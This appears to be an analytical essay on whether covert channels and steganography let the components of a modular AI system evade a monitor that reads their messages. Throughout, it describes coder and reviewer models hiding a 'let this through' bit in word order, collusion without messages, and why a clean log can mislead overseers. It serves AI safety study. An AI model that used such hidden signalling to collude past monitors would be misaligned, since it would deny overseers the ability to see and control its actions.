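# Do covert channels undermine the legibility argument for systems built from narrow models?

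## The legibility argument for systems of narrow models, and what a covert channel is

A modular AI system consists of separate models and tools that pass messages to one another, rather than one large model that handles a request from start to finish. Some AI safety researchers favour modular systems, above all those built from narrow models, which can do only one kind of task, rather than merely being assigned one. Their legibility argument is that people can oversee such a system by reading the messages between its parts, whereas the internal numbers of a single large model mean little to a human reader. Critics reply that two components with a shared code, designed or learned, could hide a second message in the wording of a readable one, and a person who read every line would miss it.

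The example throughout is a small software system. A planner breaks a request into tasks, a coder writes the code for each task, and a reviewer checks the code before anyone installs it. The three exchange short reports in English, and a monitor, which may be a person or another model, reads every report for signs of trouble. Real systems are organized similarly. *A Multi-agent AI System for Deep Learning Model Migration* (2026) describes one that separates planning, orchestration and coding, and whose agents write summaries of their work for later agents. Suppose the request concerns a company's billing program, and the danger is a flaw that would let someone divert payments. Someone or something has to think of the flaw, the coder has to write it, and the reviewer has to let it pass.

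### The argument in steps

1. Each component has limited abilities.
2. The components communicate only through messages.
3. A monitor can read everything that the messages convey.
4. Therefore a dangerous plan that spans several components would be visible to the monitor.

Under the first premise, a coder that has no information about how payments move, or about what the reviewer tends to overlook, cannot devise the diversion alone, so it needs help from elsewhere in the system. Under the second premise, that help can come through only one channel, and under the third, someone reads what passes through it. The argument needs all three premises. If the first were false, for example, a single component could plan and carry out the diversion without sending any messages.

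The conclusion is also limited to plans that need several components, so it does not cover a coder that writes bad code on its own. And "visible" means only that the evidence is in the text; a careless monitor can still miss it.

### Where the argument comes from

These steps are a reconstruction from several authors, who differ over how much each step can support. The fullest source is Drexler (2019), *Reframing Superintelligence*, which proposed a model of advanced AI called Comprehensive AI Services as an alternative to a single superintelligent agent that improves itself. The model describes a large and growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, and one of these services is the development of new ones.

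Drexler assumed that the inside of each component would stay opaque. On his account, developers exercise control at the boundaries, where they decide what information a component receives and what its training rewards, and where they can watch what flows from one component to the next. He gave two reasons to think that components would have limits. First, a component's outputs will lack any information that never entered its inputs, in training or in use. Second, training that penalises wasted computation removes abilities that the task does not need, so an efficient translation system will never plan a vehicle's route.

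He inferred from the point about information that a component "cannot transfer information that it does not have", however the components encode their communications. If the coder never receives customers' account numbers, it cannot pass them to the reviewer, even in a hidden code. The first premise is therefore still partly useful even where the third fails.

On reading what passes between components, Drexler was more guarded. He suggested training a separate network to test whether an opaque representation contains a given kind of information, but he excepted representations that are "adversarially opaque", and a deliberately hidden message is just such a case. He also proposed a check that does not depend on reading messages at all, which is to watch which services a system calls on. A system that organises food production has ordinary reasons to use services for preparing and delivering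 food. If it starts to use services for synthesising neurotoxins, that could trigger a warning. And he left one matter open for further study, namely whether coupled services might develop agent-like behaviour that nobody intended. (His argument that designers can disrupt collusion among AI systems is a separate one.)

Drexler's later open agency model is closer to the current legibility argument. Generative models propose plans, independent critics help people choose among them, and task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps. A plan may stay hidden inside a single agent, but in an open agency one component has to pass the plan to others, so it has to exist somewhere outside any model's internal numbers. As Drexler put it in a footnote, "Plans are not Transformer activations" (a Transformer is the type of network behind most language models). The downstream components must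 be able to interpret a plan in order to act on it, but in the same footnote he claimed only "with caveats" that people may be able to interpret it too. A covert channel carries information that the components can interpret but people can't.

*Role Architectures*, a companion article, applies the same approach to large language models. It recommends that each model work on separate episodes with no memory carried between them, and that any lasting store of information be in a form that people can audit. It also recommends research with detailed access to the communication between tasks. The information could be in natural language or, more ambitiously, in a neural representation built to be explainable.

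The research organisation Ought reached a similar position from a different concern, which was how developers train and judge systems. Ought defines a process-based system as one that relies on a breakdown of the task that people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps. An outcome-based system relies on end-to-end optimisation, which adjusts all the parts together according to the final result. Ought's example of a process is a medical literature review in which the system clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks whether each study was a randomised trial and whether its risk of bias is acceptable, discards those that fail, and summarises the rest. People can inspect this procedure before they know whether its conclusion is right. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) supports the approach partly on the ground that limits on "uninterpretable intermediate state" make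 it easier to know what each component is doing.

Ought also warned that some systems only look modular. MuZero, a game-playing program, has three networks, one of which appears to be a model of how the game evolves. But its developers trained all three jointly to maximise reward, so that network need not represent the game in a way a person could interpret. The same could happen to the planner, coder and reviewer. If a developer trained them together on whether the finished software worked, the training would not specifically encourage reports that mean what they appear to mean. Ought places Comprehensive AI Services between the two approaches, because its services have clear roles at large scale but developers train each service on outcomes.

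### Narrow roles and narrow models

Developers build systems of small, specialised parts. Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, connected an orchestrator, which plans, to three sub-agents: a web searcher, a coder and a file inspector. The sub-agents could communicate only with the orchestrator. When each model had 8 billion parameters and the orchestrator reasoned at length before acting, the system scored 23.0% on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that call for tools. A single 32-billion-parameter model with direct access to the same tools got the same score. On AIME, a mathematics competition, the system scored 55.0% and the single model 45.0%, but the system scored slightly lower than the single model on two other benchmarks. The comparison included no model above 32 billion parameters, so it doesn't show whether such systems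 can match the largest models.

Another result bears on the first premise. When Żywot and colleagues cut the sub-agents to 1.7 billion parameters, the GAIA score did not change. At least on this benchmark, weak executors seem to reduce performance little if the planner is good. That is encouraging for anyone who wants limited components, but it also suggests that ability will concentrate in the planner.

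However, the sub-agents in this system have narrow roles without being narrow models. All the parts of the system are general-purpose language models from the Qwen3 family, and the sub-agents are set apart mainly by the tools they can use. Drexler warned readers of the open agency model against this confusion, writing that "division of labor does not imply division of competence". His architecture describes roles and the relations between them, and he allowed that large models of any capability could fill every role.

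In one experiment, *Symphony-Coord* (2026) uses a single model, DeepSeek-V3, as five "agents" by giving it five different sets of instructions. One set tells the model that it is a code implementation specialist, but that agent retains every ability that the other four have.

Commercial developers also tend to use broad models. In the survey behind *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), 59% of deployed agents coordinated more than one model, but some teams ran several only because an upgrade would have broken a working product. Of the 20 teams that gave detailed interviews, 17 used closed-source models, mostly the frontier models of the time. *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities* (2026), which summarises the survey's findings, reports that 70% relied on prompting off-the-shelf models without tuning their weights. Drexler expected cost to push developers to strip out off-task abilities,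 but many have found it cheaper to reuse one broad model with a new prompt.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a way to get from narrow roles to narrower models. Developers would log the calls an agent makes for a narrow function, then use the log to fine-tune a small expert model for that function. This is a position paper that argues for such systems and does not report deployments. Fine-tuning a general model does not guarantee that its other abilities disappear, so a developer who wanted to rely on the first premise would have to test for them.

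If one general model fills all three roles in the billing example, the first premise loses most of its force. The coder and the reviewer can each work out how to divert a payment, so they need to exchange little information, perhaps only a signal to begin. The remaining safeguard is control over what each component receives during a task. A general model acting as the coder still cannot pass on the account numbers if it was never given them.

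### Covert channels and steganography

The idea of a covert channel predates language models. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to stop it from leaking the data to the program's owner. Blocking files and messages is not enough. For instance, the owner has to receive a bill, and the program could encode the data in the amount. A strict format for bills reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Lampson thought eliminating it would take far more drastic measures. The program could also leak data by varying how heavily it loads the machine, which another program running at the same time could observe.

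Lampson calls only the signal through machine load a covert channel, because nobody intended the load to transfer information. He calls the bill a "legitimate channel", which the program misuses. Usage later shifted. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen applies "covert channel" to processes that are forbidden to communicate but do so through shared resources. He applies "information hiding" to parties who are allowed to communicate under censorship and who smuggle extra information along with the permitted content. Hidden messages between the planner, coder and reviewer would therefore count as information hiding, because the three are supposed to communicate. The debate about language models needs a wider definition that covers both cases, in which a covert channel is any way of passing information through something not meant to carry it, such as the choice between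 two equivalent wordings.

Steganography means hiding a message inside ordinary-looking content so that its presence goes unnoticed. *Public Key Steganography* credits the best-known formulation to Simmons, who imagined two prisoners planning an escape. A warden carries and reads all their letters, and will stop the correspondence if anything seems unusual. An encrypted letter would make him suspicious, so the prisoners must hide the plan in letters that look innocent. In a modular system, the components correspond to the prisoners and the monitor to the warden. One important difference is that Simmons's prisoners want to escape and set out to deceive the warden, whereas the definition of a modular system doesn't require its components to share a purpose or a code.

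In the billing example, the coder has finished a change and must report to the reviewer. It could write "All tests pass, and the change is ready for review" or "The change is ready for review, and all tests pass." Both sentences are true, and a reader has no reason to prefer either. But if the coder's choice depends on some further fact, and the reviewer has a rule for interpreting the choice, the report carries one bit beyond its meaning, which might stand for "let this one through". A bit is the information in a choice between two equally likely options.

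The monitor has read every word of the coder's report and understood it correctly, and nothing in the report is false or garbled. The third premise claims both that the monitor can understand what each message means and that this meaning is all the message conveys to its receiver. The first claim holds for this report, but the second does not, because the reviewer has a rule for interpreting the order of the clauses. Without that rule, the order would be only a habit of style and would convey nothing extra. Almost any English text could be worded in more than one way, so having a choice of wording is not by itself evidence that a channel is in use.

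### Two other ways for oversight to fail

Covert channels are easy to confuse with messages that are openly unreadable. *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) lists six systems whose models exchange internal representations instead of text. Some send hidden states, the numbers a model computes on the way to its next word, and others send the cache in which a model keeps its processed context. This is more efficient because, as *Selective and Hybrid-State Communication for Latent Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains, one model doesn't have to turn its internal state into words and the next doesn't have to process those words again. The third premise fails here as well, but an operator who wants legible messages can see that these are not legible and refuse to use them. Messages that carry a covert channel look readable, so the operator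 has no obvious reason to refuse them.

Communication outside the monitored interface breaks the second premise instead. Lampson showed that two programs can signal to each other through a file lock: one opens and closes a file while the other tests whether the file is free. Modular AI systems also share resources. In the system that Żywot and colleagues built, the sub-agents write their results to a common memory that the orchestrator reads, so a monitor that checked only direct messages would miss part of the traffic. An operator can fix this by finding each such route and closing or monitoring it, though Lampson doubted that any rigorous method would identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. An operator who finds a stray file lock can usually remove it without harming the work, but the coder's report to the reviewer has to stay because the reviewer needs it.

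## The case that covert channels are a fatal flaw

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) gives the fullest recent account of why operators should worry about a channel they cannot close. He takes Lampson's case of a customer and an untrusted billing program, replaces the fixed programs with learned agents that can reason about one another, and concludes that the resulting problem "cannot be solved comprehensively in practice".

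His claim is about what can be guaranteed. He does not say that deployed systems are full of hidden messages, or that one large model would be safer than several small ones. He advises designing systems so that any remaining hidden communication cannot cause unacceptable harm. His conclusion is fatal to the legibility argument if someone offers it as a proof of safety, but if they offer it as one source of evidence, how much his conclusion weakens it depends on how often components would hide information and how well they would hide it.

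### Small leaks and large harms

Lampson advised reducing the capacity of any covert channel that nobody can remove. This caps how much confidential data can escape, since the total cannot exceed the capacity per message times the number of messages. Schroeder de Witt accepts the cap but denies that it also limits the harm.

A fixed program that leaks doesn't select the most damaging information to leak first. In his example, it is no more likely to reveal a customer's credit score than an arbitrary fragment of the record. A strategic sender, one that can work out the consequences of what it sends, can use the whole channel for the most damaging fact. If the sender and receiver share enough background knowledge to settle on the same fact without discussing it, the channel has to carry only the answer, which can be as short as a single bit.

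He gives several reasons why learned agents fit this description. Nobody can fully specify how such an agent behaves, so nobody can certify it as an engineer might certify a small program. Cooperative tasks also tend to have many equally good conventions, and training settles on one partly by chance, so an observer who cannot repeat the training doesn't know which convention to expect. If the coder always puts the test result at the start of its report, the monitor can't tell from the habit alone whether it means anything to the reviewer.

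More capable models would presumably make better monitors too. Schroeder de Witt replies that the gains are lopsided, because monitors mainly improve at reading, probing and narrowing the channel, while agents improve at choosing what to send through whatever remains. He supports this claim about tendencies with evidence about separate skills. For example, he cites Motwani and colleagues, who found in tests that leading models were improving quickly at the abilities involved. He describes some of his other evidence as preliminary.

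According to the note, a cap on leakage still limits harm if the sender is not strategic, if the parties lack the common knowledge to single out a harmful fact, or if the remaining capacity is smaller than the information in the most harmful fact. Reducing capacity that far is very hard when the harmful fact is a plain yes or no, but narrow models might well meet one of the other conditions. A coder that can only write code cannot work out which fact about the billing program would do the most damage, and it may share little background with the reviewer. Schroeder de Witt's argument is therefore weakest against systems of narrow models and strongest against the general-purpose models that developers usually place in narrow roles. Drexler's point that a component cannot pass on what it never received also still holds.

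### What "undetectable" means

All this matters much less if a monitor can spot the hidden messages. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, a paper first presented in 1998, set the usual mathematical standard for when it can't. He treated the monitor's job as a statistical test between two explanations of a message: either it is ordinary, or it carries a payload. Each explanation assigns a probability to every possible text. Call the two sets of probabilities P_cover and P_hidden. A method of hiding messages is ε-secure if

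D(P_cover || P_hidden) ≤ ε

where D is the relative entropy, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

D(P_cover || P_hidden) = Σ P_cover(x) · log₂ [ P_cover(x) / P_hidden(x) ]

The sum runs over all possible texts x. It equals zero when the two distributions are identical and is positive otherwise.

The definition limits what any monitor can detect. Cachin showed that a monitor which never raises a false alarm must miss a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−ε). At ε = 1 it misses at least half of hidden messages, and at ε = 0.1 at least 93%. At ε = 0, which Cachin calls perfect security, a monitor that sees only the text flags messages with a payload exactly as often as innocent ones, however much computing power it has, because the payload leaves no statistical trace.

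The coder's two wordings show why it matters that ε is exactly zero. Suppose the coder ordinarily mentions the tests first in nine reports out of ten, but in only half of the reports that carry a payload. D is then about 0.53 bits. The monitor learns very little from a single report, but over twenty reports it would expect to see the usual order about eighteen times from an innocent coder and about ten times from one sending payloads. In general, when ε is above zero, a monitor that knows both distributions can reduce its chance of a miss exponentially as independent messages accumulate. When ε is zero, extra reports don't help it. Components that work together all day produce many reports, so a method with a small but nonzero ε could still be detected.

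A hidden message is statistically undetectable only if the sender matches the distribution of ordinary messages exactly. For a long time this looked impossible for real text, because nobody has an exact model of how a person writes. In Quanta Magazine's *Secret Messages Can Hide in AI-Generated Media*, Cachin says of human-written text that "this is not feasible". But a language model computes an explicit probability for every possible next word, so the distribution of its text is known exactly.

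Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) proved in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* that perfect security is attainable for any machine-generated content whose distribution the parties know. Earlier methods with that guarantee worked only for special cases, such as strings of random bits. They also tested their method on text from GPT-2, an early language model, and on machine-generated speech and images. The difference between ordinary output and output carrying a hidden message was no larger than the computer's rounding error. Three earlier methods produced differences many orders of magnitude larger.

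Jessica Fridrich, who studies hidden data in digital media, told Quanta Magazine that "everything depends on what will be typical". Machine-written text may attract attention when a person sends it to a friend, but it is typical between the planner, the coder and the reviewer, which exchange nothing else.

### Whether the theorem's assumptions hold between components

Cachin warned against reading too much into his own model. If ordinary traffic consisted of random bits, an encrypted message would be perfectly secure, but no prison warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. Such a theorem applies to a real system only to the extent that its assumptions match the system's traffic. The proof by Schroeder de Witt and colleagues makes three relevant assumptions: both parties know the distribution of ordinary messages, they already share a secret key, and every message arrives unaltered.

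The receiver needs to know the sender's output distribution, meaning how likely the sender was to write each word given everything it had read. Using one general model as both coder and reviewer helps, because the two have the same weights. But the reviewer has not seen the coder's instructions or working notes, which change the probabilities. A component that only reads and writes text also has no direct access to the probabilities behind its own words. Tools may supply a skill that a model lacks, and in *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Rippin, Marshall and colleagues (2026) now see coordination between agents, not skill, as the main barrier.

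The assumption is much harder to meet with separately trained narrow models, because the reviewer would need an accurate model of the coder's prose, and it would be strange for a narrow reviewer to have one. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues themselves call the assumption "often unrealistic", partly because ordinary content changes with time and context.

When the sender's knowledge is imperfect, ε rises above zero and detection becomes possible in principle, but only if the monitor has a reference for what ordinary reports look like. The operator can collect examples by running the coder thousands of times. However, if the coder's ordinary reports already carry payloads, the examples will carry them too.

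The theorem assumes that the two parties receive a shared private key through a secure channel before they start. Components that meet only on a monitored channel can't share a key this way, and if they keep no memory between tasks, as Drexler recommends, they can't store one for later. Shared weights are a poor substitute for a key because whoever trained or hosts the model also has them. Taken strictly, then, the theorem doesn't apply to a well-isolated system.

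Schroeder de Witt points to later work in which two parties that share no key beforehand can establish one over the channel being monitored, as long as the text allows enough variation. These methods are secure only against monitors with realistic limits on computing power, but every actual monitor has such limits, so the weaker guarantee helps the operator little. The two components must still use compatible methods, and the mathematics does not guarantee that separately trained models will choose them.

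**Unaltered delivery.** Software normally passes a report along exactly as written, which favours the sender of a hidden message. This is also the assumption an operator can most easily break, by having something rewrite each report on the way. According to Schroeder de Witt, none of the methods he surveys has a principled guarantee against a monitor that deliberately changes messages, though some tolerate simple random errors.

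A system of isolated, separately trained narrow models therefore violates at least one of the theorem's assumptions, and probably two, even before the operator rewrites anything. A system that uses one general model with broad tool access for every role comes much closer to satisfying them. In both cases, the legibility argument has to rest on facts about the components, such as what information they hold, what they have in common and what they can compute, because careful reading alone cannot support it.

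### Yudkowsky's objection

The case needs a reason to expect systems to use covert channels, as well as proof that the channels can exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, offered such a reason in the comments under Drexler's 2022 post, which argued that designers can prevent superintelligent systems from colluding. Yudkowsky asked readers to imagine twenty entities much smarter than themselves, each of which does better if all cooperate than if all betray one another, and saw "a certain hubris in imagining that you can get them to defect". If the designer arranges the incentives so that betrayal looks best, he argued, the entities will find some other arrangement, possibly one the designer never thought of.

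Another commenter objected that systems with unrelated goals have no more reason to cooperate with each other than with people. Yudkowsky answered that systems can gain from cooperating even if their goals differ, unless the goals are direct opposites or something equally exotic. Each system could predict the others' reasoning well enough to cooperate on condition that they do the same. People could not predict the systems that well, so they would be left out of the bargain.

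Systems can cooperate in this way without exchanging messages, open or coded, if each can work out what the others will do. The monitor could then read a log that contained no hidden messages while the systems acted together. This objection is therefore broader than the worry about covert channels. It is an objection to the premise that each component has limited abilities, because only a very capable component could infer the others' intentions without communicating with them.

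Yudkowsky did not claim to have proved it, and he did not expect a formal proof. He allowed that in some possible set of twenty superintelligences, one would betray the rest. Drexler responded in a forum comment, collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, that dismissing a promising approach "calls for something like a theorem".

It is doubtful that the objection applies to narrow models at all. It assumes entities that out-think their designers, that stand to gain from outcomes beyond their assigned task, and that can model one another's reasoning. A coder with no abilities outside coding cannot do the modelling, and it would be odd for its training to give it a stake in who receives the diverted payments. Yudkowsky more or less conceded this in the same exchange. He could accept that relatively weak systems might fail to cooperate. His doubt was whether anyone could do enough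 with weak systems to protect the world from stronger ones that others would build a few months later, which is a question about usefulness and timing. (Drexler thought they could, by putting such systems to work on engineering, planning and the testing of defences.)

Yudkowsky went on to prefer a kind of narrowness. He thought people would be safer, though still likely to fail, with one system that worked on a single engineering problem and never reasoned about minds, with an alarm in case it started to. He preferred this to a group of AI systems set to catch each other's deceptions, because those systems have to think about other minds and about deceit. This is awkward for the billing example, because although the coder could perhaps be narrow in his sense, a model that reads every report for signs of a hidden scheme could not. If that model is very capable, the operator has also added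 another system that could join the collusion.

### The false-assurance argument

Another argument is that if components could pass some dangerous plans to each other unseen, and people relax when the log looks clean, then a clean log would reduce vigilance by more than it reduces the risk. This argument doesn't depend on superintelligence or perfect security.

Suppose, for example, that 100 jobs involve a dangerous plan that spans several components, and that a monitor catches 90% of the plans that components discuss openly but none of those they hide. If all 100 plans are open, 10 get past the monitor. If half are hidden, 55 do, made up of the 50 hidden plans and 5 of the open ones. An operator who assumes that the readable messages contain everything the components communicate will expect 10 missed plans when there are actually 55.

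Suppose also that the operator already tests all finished code, and that these tests stop half of the dangerous plans, whether open or hidden. Tests alone let 50 plans through, and tests and monitor together let through about 28. But if the operator trusts the clean log enough to drop the tests, 55 get through, which is more than with tests alone. With these figures, replacing the tests with the monitor makes the system less safe once more than about 44 of the 100 plans are hidden.

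Schroeder de Witt's argument suggests that the hidden share would grow with capability, because more capable models are better at hiding messages. Logs would then be least informative about the systems that most need watching. He says that oversight which relies on readable channels may "fail precisely in the regime where strategic confinement becomes relevant". He adds that active checks could also mislead. An overseer might pose as a fellow component and send a message to see whether anything answers in code. If components can authenticate their hidden messages, they can ignore the impostor, so the overseer would get no coded reply whether or not a channel exists.

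Drexler, on the other side of the debate, agreed in one of his comments that using the forms of human language does not ensure that people can interpret what systems exchange. He thought it reasonable to expect that capable AI systems could learn to interpret and explain messages between other systems, whether in words or vectors, and he thought this worth pursuing. But he added that "it seems unwise to rely on it".

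The false-assurance argument is weakest in its claim about people. Schroeder de Witt says that designers "often read into" confinement guarantees more than those guarantees imply, but he doesn't measure how operators behave after a run of clean logs. Some might keep every other safeguard in place, and for them the monitor is a clear benefit, as the figure of 28 shows. The argument also depends heavily on the hidden share, which could be close to zero for narrow models that have no common code. An operator can't learn that share from the log, because a well-hidden plan leaves the same record as no plan, so the estimate has to come from experiments on the components.

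## The case that covert channels can be kept manageable

Drexler argues that collusion among question-answering systems "can readily be avoided", even if the systems are superintelligent and nobody trusts any one of them. He thinks the design of the group prevents collusion, so he expects that putting several untrusted systems to work on a problem can "improve rather than degrade safety". He first made this argument in his 2019 report, reworked it for the 2022 post on which Yudkowsky commented, and repeated it in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025).

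Drexler claims that some workable design exists. He takes his opponents to be saying that very capable systems will collude under any design, so a single design that prevented collusion would prove them wrong. Describing another design that fails therefore doesn't refute him. One commenter on the 2022 post reasonably found this standard unhelpful, because people choosing between approaches need to know how likely each is to work. An operator who learns that a safe design exists still has to find out whether their own system is safe, which depends on the conditions Drexler attaches.

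### What makes collusion fragile

Drexler lists six conditions that tend to disrupt collusion. He was discussing deceptive answers in general, not hidden codes, but in the billing example the conditions would work roughly as follows.

1. Collusion needs many participants. A coder and one reviewer might fall into a common habit by chance. It is much less likely that a coder and ten reviewers would all attach the same meaning to the order of two clauses.
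2. One defector is enough to ruin it. Suppose any of the ten reviewers can block a change, and each would go along with the coder's signal with probability 0.8. If they decide independently, all ten go along only about 11% of the time.
3. The components differ in training history or in objectives. Different histories make a shared code less likely. Opposed objectives remove the motive to use one, since a reviewer trained to find flaws does better by reporting the flaw than by hiding it.
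4. Communication runs through a few narrow channels. A fixed form with a handful of fields leaves the coder little choice of wording, and gives the two components nowhere to negotiate a code.
5. Each decision stands alone, and components see little of what the others do. Components that work together every day could arrive at a convention by trial and error. A reviewer that starts afresh with each change has no earlier trials to build on, and a coder that never learns whether its change passed can't tell whether a signal worked.
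6. The components lack common knowledge of their circumstances. A reviewer that sees one function, without knowing that it handles payments, has no idea what there is to divert. Schroeder de Witt allows nearly the same exception to his own argument.

Drexler argues that these conditions take little extra effort because good engineering produces them anyway. Competing proposals and independent critics improve the quality of answers, and models that stay fixed during use give stable results. That may be true of a system built for reliability from the start. But developers who reuse one broad model with different prompts mostly fail to meet the third condition, and a shared memory weakens the fifth. Keeping models fixed also doesn't stop components from using a code they learned in training, since they would still have it at every fresh start.

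The commenter pressed Drexler on copies of a single model, which have little reason to betray one another. Drexler agreed that copies need care, and said that for some purposes a designer must treat several copies as one source of information. In the example of the ten reviewers, if all ten are copies reading the same report, the chance that they all go along is close to 80%, not 11%. But he thought copies still couldn't coordinate around a new fact that hasn't reached them through any channel, or time their actions together without a common clock. An auditor can also repeatedly restart a copy from a saved state and try different inputs, which makes deception riskier for the copy.

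### Large ensembles and two-player games

The researcher known online as davidad, who later wrote the programme thesis for Safeguarded AI at ARIA, a British research funding agency, takes an intermediate view. In answers to anticipated questions, posted under his proposal *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, he finds Drexler's case convincing but thinks preventing collusion takes "nontrivial design and large ensembles". He sides with Yudkowsky on unconstrained games between two players, where he expects the probability of collusion to approach 1 as the players become more superintelligent. He gives the example of debate, a proposed method in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.

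He gives no derivation and has since called the post largely outdated, so his answer is an informed judgement. But it does suggest which of Drexler's conditions he would rely on. He expects debaters to collude eventually, even though their objectives are opposed by design, so he must doubt that opposed objectives are enough when there are only two players and nothing else constrains them.

The coder and the reviewer fall between his two cases. They are constrained because the planner sets the task and a monitor reads the reports. But if the reviewer alone can approve a change, a scheme needs only two participants. Adding reviewers from separate developers, each able to block a change, would bring the system closer to his large ensemble.

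davidad also relies on a different kind of protection, which is to give capable AI systems roles where cheating gains them little. Some checking programs search for a proof that a piece of software has a required property. A clever guess about where to look can speed up the search enormously, but a bad guess cannot make the program accept a false proof. If such a checker replaced the reviewer, an AI system could supply the guesses, and a hidden "let this one through" from the coder would at worst waste time. This protection doesn't depend on anyone finding or closing the channel. It does depend on people stating the required property correctly, and on proofs of this kind being feasible for real software. davidad presents feasibility as a hypothesis.

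### Compared with what?

Even if some payload gets through despite all this, an operator has to compare the system with the alternative, which is often one large model whose layers exchange numbers that nobody reads. Drexler makes a similar contrast in *The Open Agency Model*, where he prefers "open agencies" to "opaque, unitary agents", but he does not compare how much information goes unread in each. The claim that more goes unread in the single large model is an inference from the dimensions of typical models.

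In a model that represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as 4,000 16-bit numbers, each layer passes 64,000 bits per token to the next. A token of output text, chosen from a vocabulary of about 152,000, can carry at most 17.2 bits, so it would take about 3,700 tokens of text to carry as much as one layer passes on for a single token. Much of the internal data is probably redundant, so the ratio of useful information is smaller. But text reaches 17.2 bits per token only if it is random gibberish, so a payload hidden in an ordinary-looking report has to be far smaller than that limit.

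Splitting a system into parts changes how a plan gets from where it forms to where it takes effect. In a single model, later steps can draw on the internal states of earlier ones. In a modular system whose parts share no internal states, whatever the planner worked out has to reach the coder as text. The planner, the coder and the reviewer are still neural networks, though, and their layers are just as unreadable as those of a large model.

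Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a way to measure part of this difference. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of operations, each needing the result of the one before, that a system can carry out without passing through a step people can interpret. For the largest Gemma 3 model, with 27 billion parameters, they calculate an upper bound of 11,662 when every token of text counts as interpretable. If a model of that size instead fed its final internal state back into itself for a thousand steps, the bound would be about a thousand times higher, at nearly 12 million. A persistent memory that stores unreadable internal states removes any limit based on the size of the model, so the form of a system's memory matters as much as the form of its messages.

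*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to groups of agents. Agents that exchange text have no more opaque depth than a single pass through one model, however long they work together. If they exchange internal states instead, the longest chain of those states determines the depth. By this measure, a modular system that communicates in text is far more open than a model that reasons in hidden states, but only as open as an ordinary reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning in a chain of thought. The modular system's remaining advantage over the ordinary model is the one about quantity, since the coder has no access to the planner's internal states.

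Single models may be becoming harder to read, which would strengthen the case for modular systems. Sheffield and colleagues report that the chain of thought of OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is substantially harder to monitor than its predecessors'. They consider greater depth a plausible contributor but say the cause is unclear, and OpenAI's chief scientist has said Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Developers could also use such models as components of modular systems.

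All of these scores assume that people can interpret the text. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) shows how much the scores depend on that assumption. DiffusionGemma drafts text and revises it over as many as 48 steps, passing an intermediate version from each step to the next. Its opaque depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary Gemma model if the intermediate versions are uninterpretable, but 1.1 times if they are interpretable. Steganography doesn't fit neatly into either case. Sheffield and colleagues deliberately leave it out of their measure so that anyone can calculate the depth before training starts. Their measure therefore counts text as a readable step even where training has made it illegible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept that Transformers can support undetectable steganographic computation, and expect that fine-tuning could eventually train a model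 to do it. They also cite tests from 2025 in which models that needed to reason in writing struggled to get past a monitor.

However, a hidden code would not make a modular system as opaque as a single network. A depth score treats each message as either readable or unreadable, but a report with one hidden bit is still almost entirely readable. One bit can tell the reviewer to approve a change, but a weak coder would need instructions for diverting a payment, and those would have to appear in the open text or be hidden across many messages. A modular system therefore has a much larger advantage over a single network when its models are narrow than when every component could work out the scheme for itself.

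The comparison may not survive the false-assurance argument if the readable log leads the operator to stop testing. In the earlier example of 100 dangerous plans, the operator of a single opaque model would have only the tests and would miss 50. The operator of the leaky modular system would miss about 28 if they both tested and monitored the log, but 55 if they stopped testing. However, a model that reasons in writing can encourage the same complacency, since a clean chain of thought also looks like a complete account.

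### Several partial defences

This case does not require any one defence to be perfect. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, describe a general shift in AI safety from seeking one highly reliable technique to combining several imperfect ones, as nuclear engineers do. In their example, a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred leaves a 1% chance of disaster, while ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten leave a chance of one in ten billion if they fail independently. If they always fail together, the chance is one in ten, the same as with only one of them.

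The defences usually proposed against covert channels are a limit on capacity, paraphrasing, weak components, no memory between tasks, and models from different developers. Suppose that each fails in 20% of attempts to pass a harmful signal, and that a signal gets through only if all five fail. If the failures are independent, about 3 attempts in 10,000 succeed. Now suppose that in 5% of attempts the components are capable enough to defeat all five defences at once, while each defence still fails 20% of the time overall. About 5% of attempts then succeed, which is more than 150 times as many. A sixth defence with the same weakness would hardly change that figure. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the operator should worry more about anything that could defeat all the defences at once than about their average quality.

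One very capable general model in every role could plausibly get around these defences. Limiting capacity does little if the sender can work out which single bit matters most, and paraphrasing is less effective if the sender anticipates it. Identical models may not need memory to coordinate, because each could arrive at the same convention afresh every time. And the operator has already given up variety by using one model throughout. Using weak components is the only one of the five defences that affects all the others, because a component that cannot plan ahead or model its partners is also less able to exploit the gaps they leave. If an operator overestimates how weak the components are, the other four defences are all likely to be less effective than they seem.

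Using different models helps with some of this, though perhaps less than their number suggests. Small models are often distilled, meaning they are trained on the outputs of a larger model. Sheffield and colleagues warn that a model distilled from one with high opaque depth could inherit skills it would not have learned alone, and they consider steganography in the chain of thought especially worrying. Different specialists might therefore be distilled from the same model, and possibly inherit the same hidden code.

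The burden of using these measures is another shared cause of failure. Dung and Mai count unwillingness to accept the burdens of safety among the conditions that can undermine many techniques at once. Rewriting every message takes time and money, weak components may do worse work, and several unrelated models are harder to maintain than one. A developer in a hurry might drop all three measures together, even if no component had circumvented any of them.

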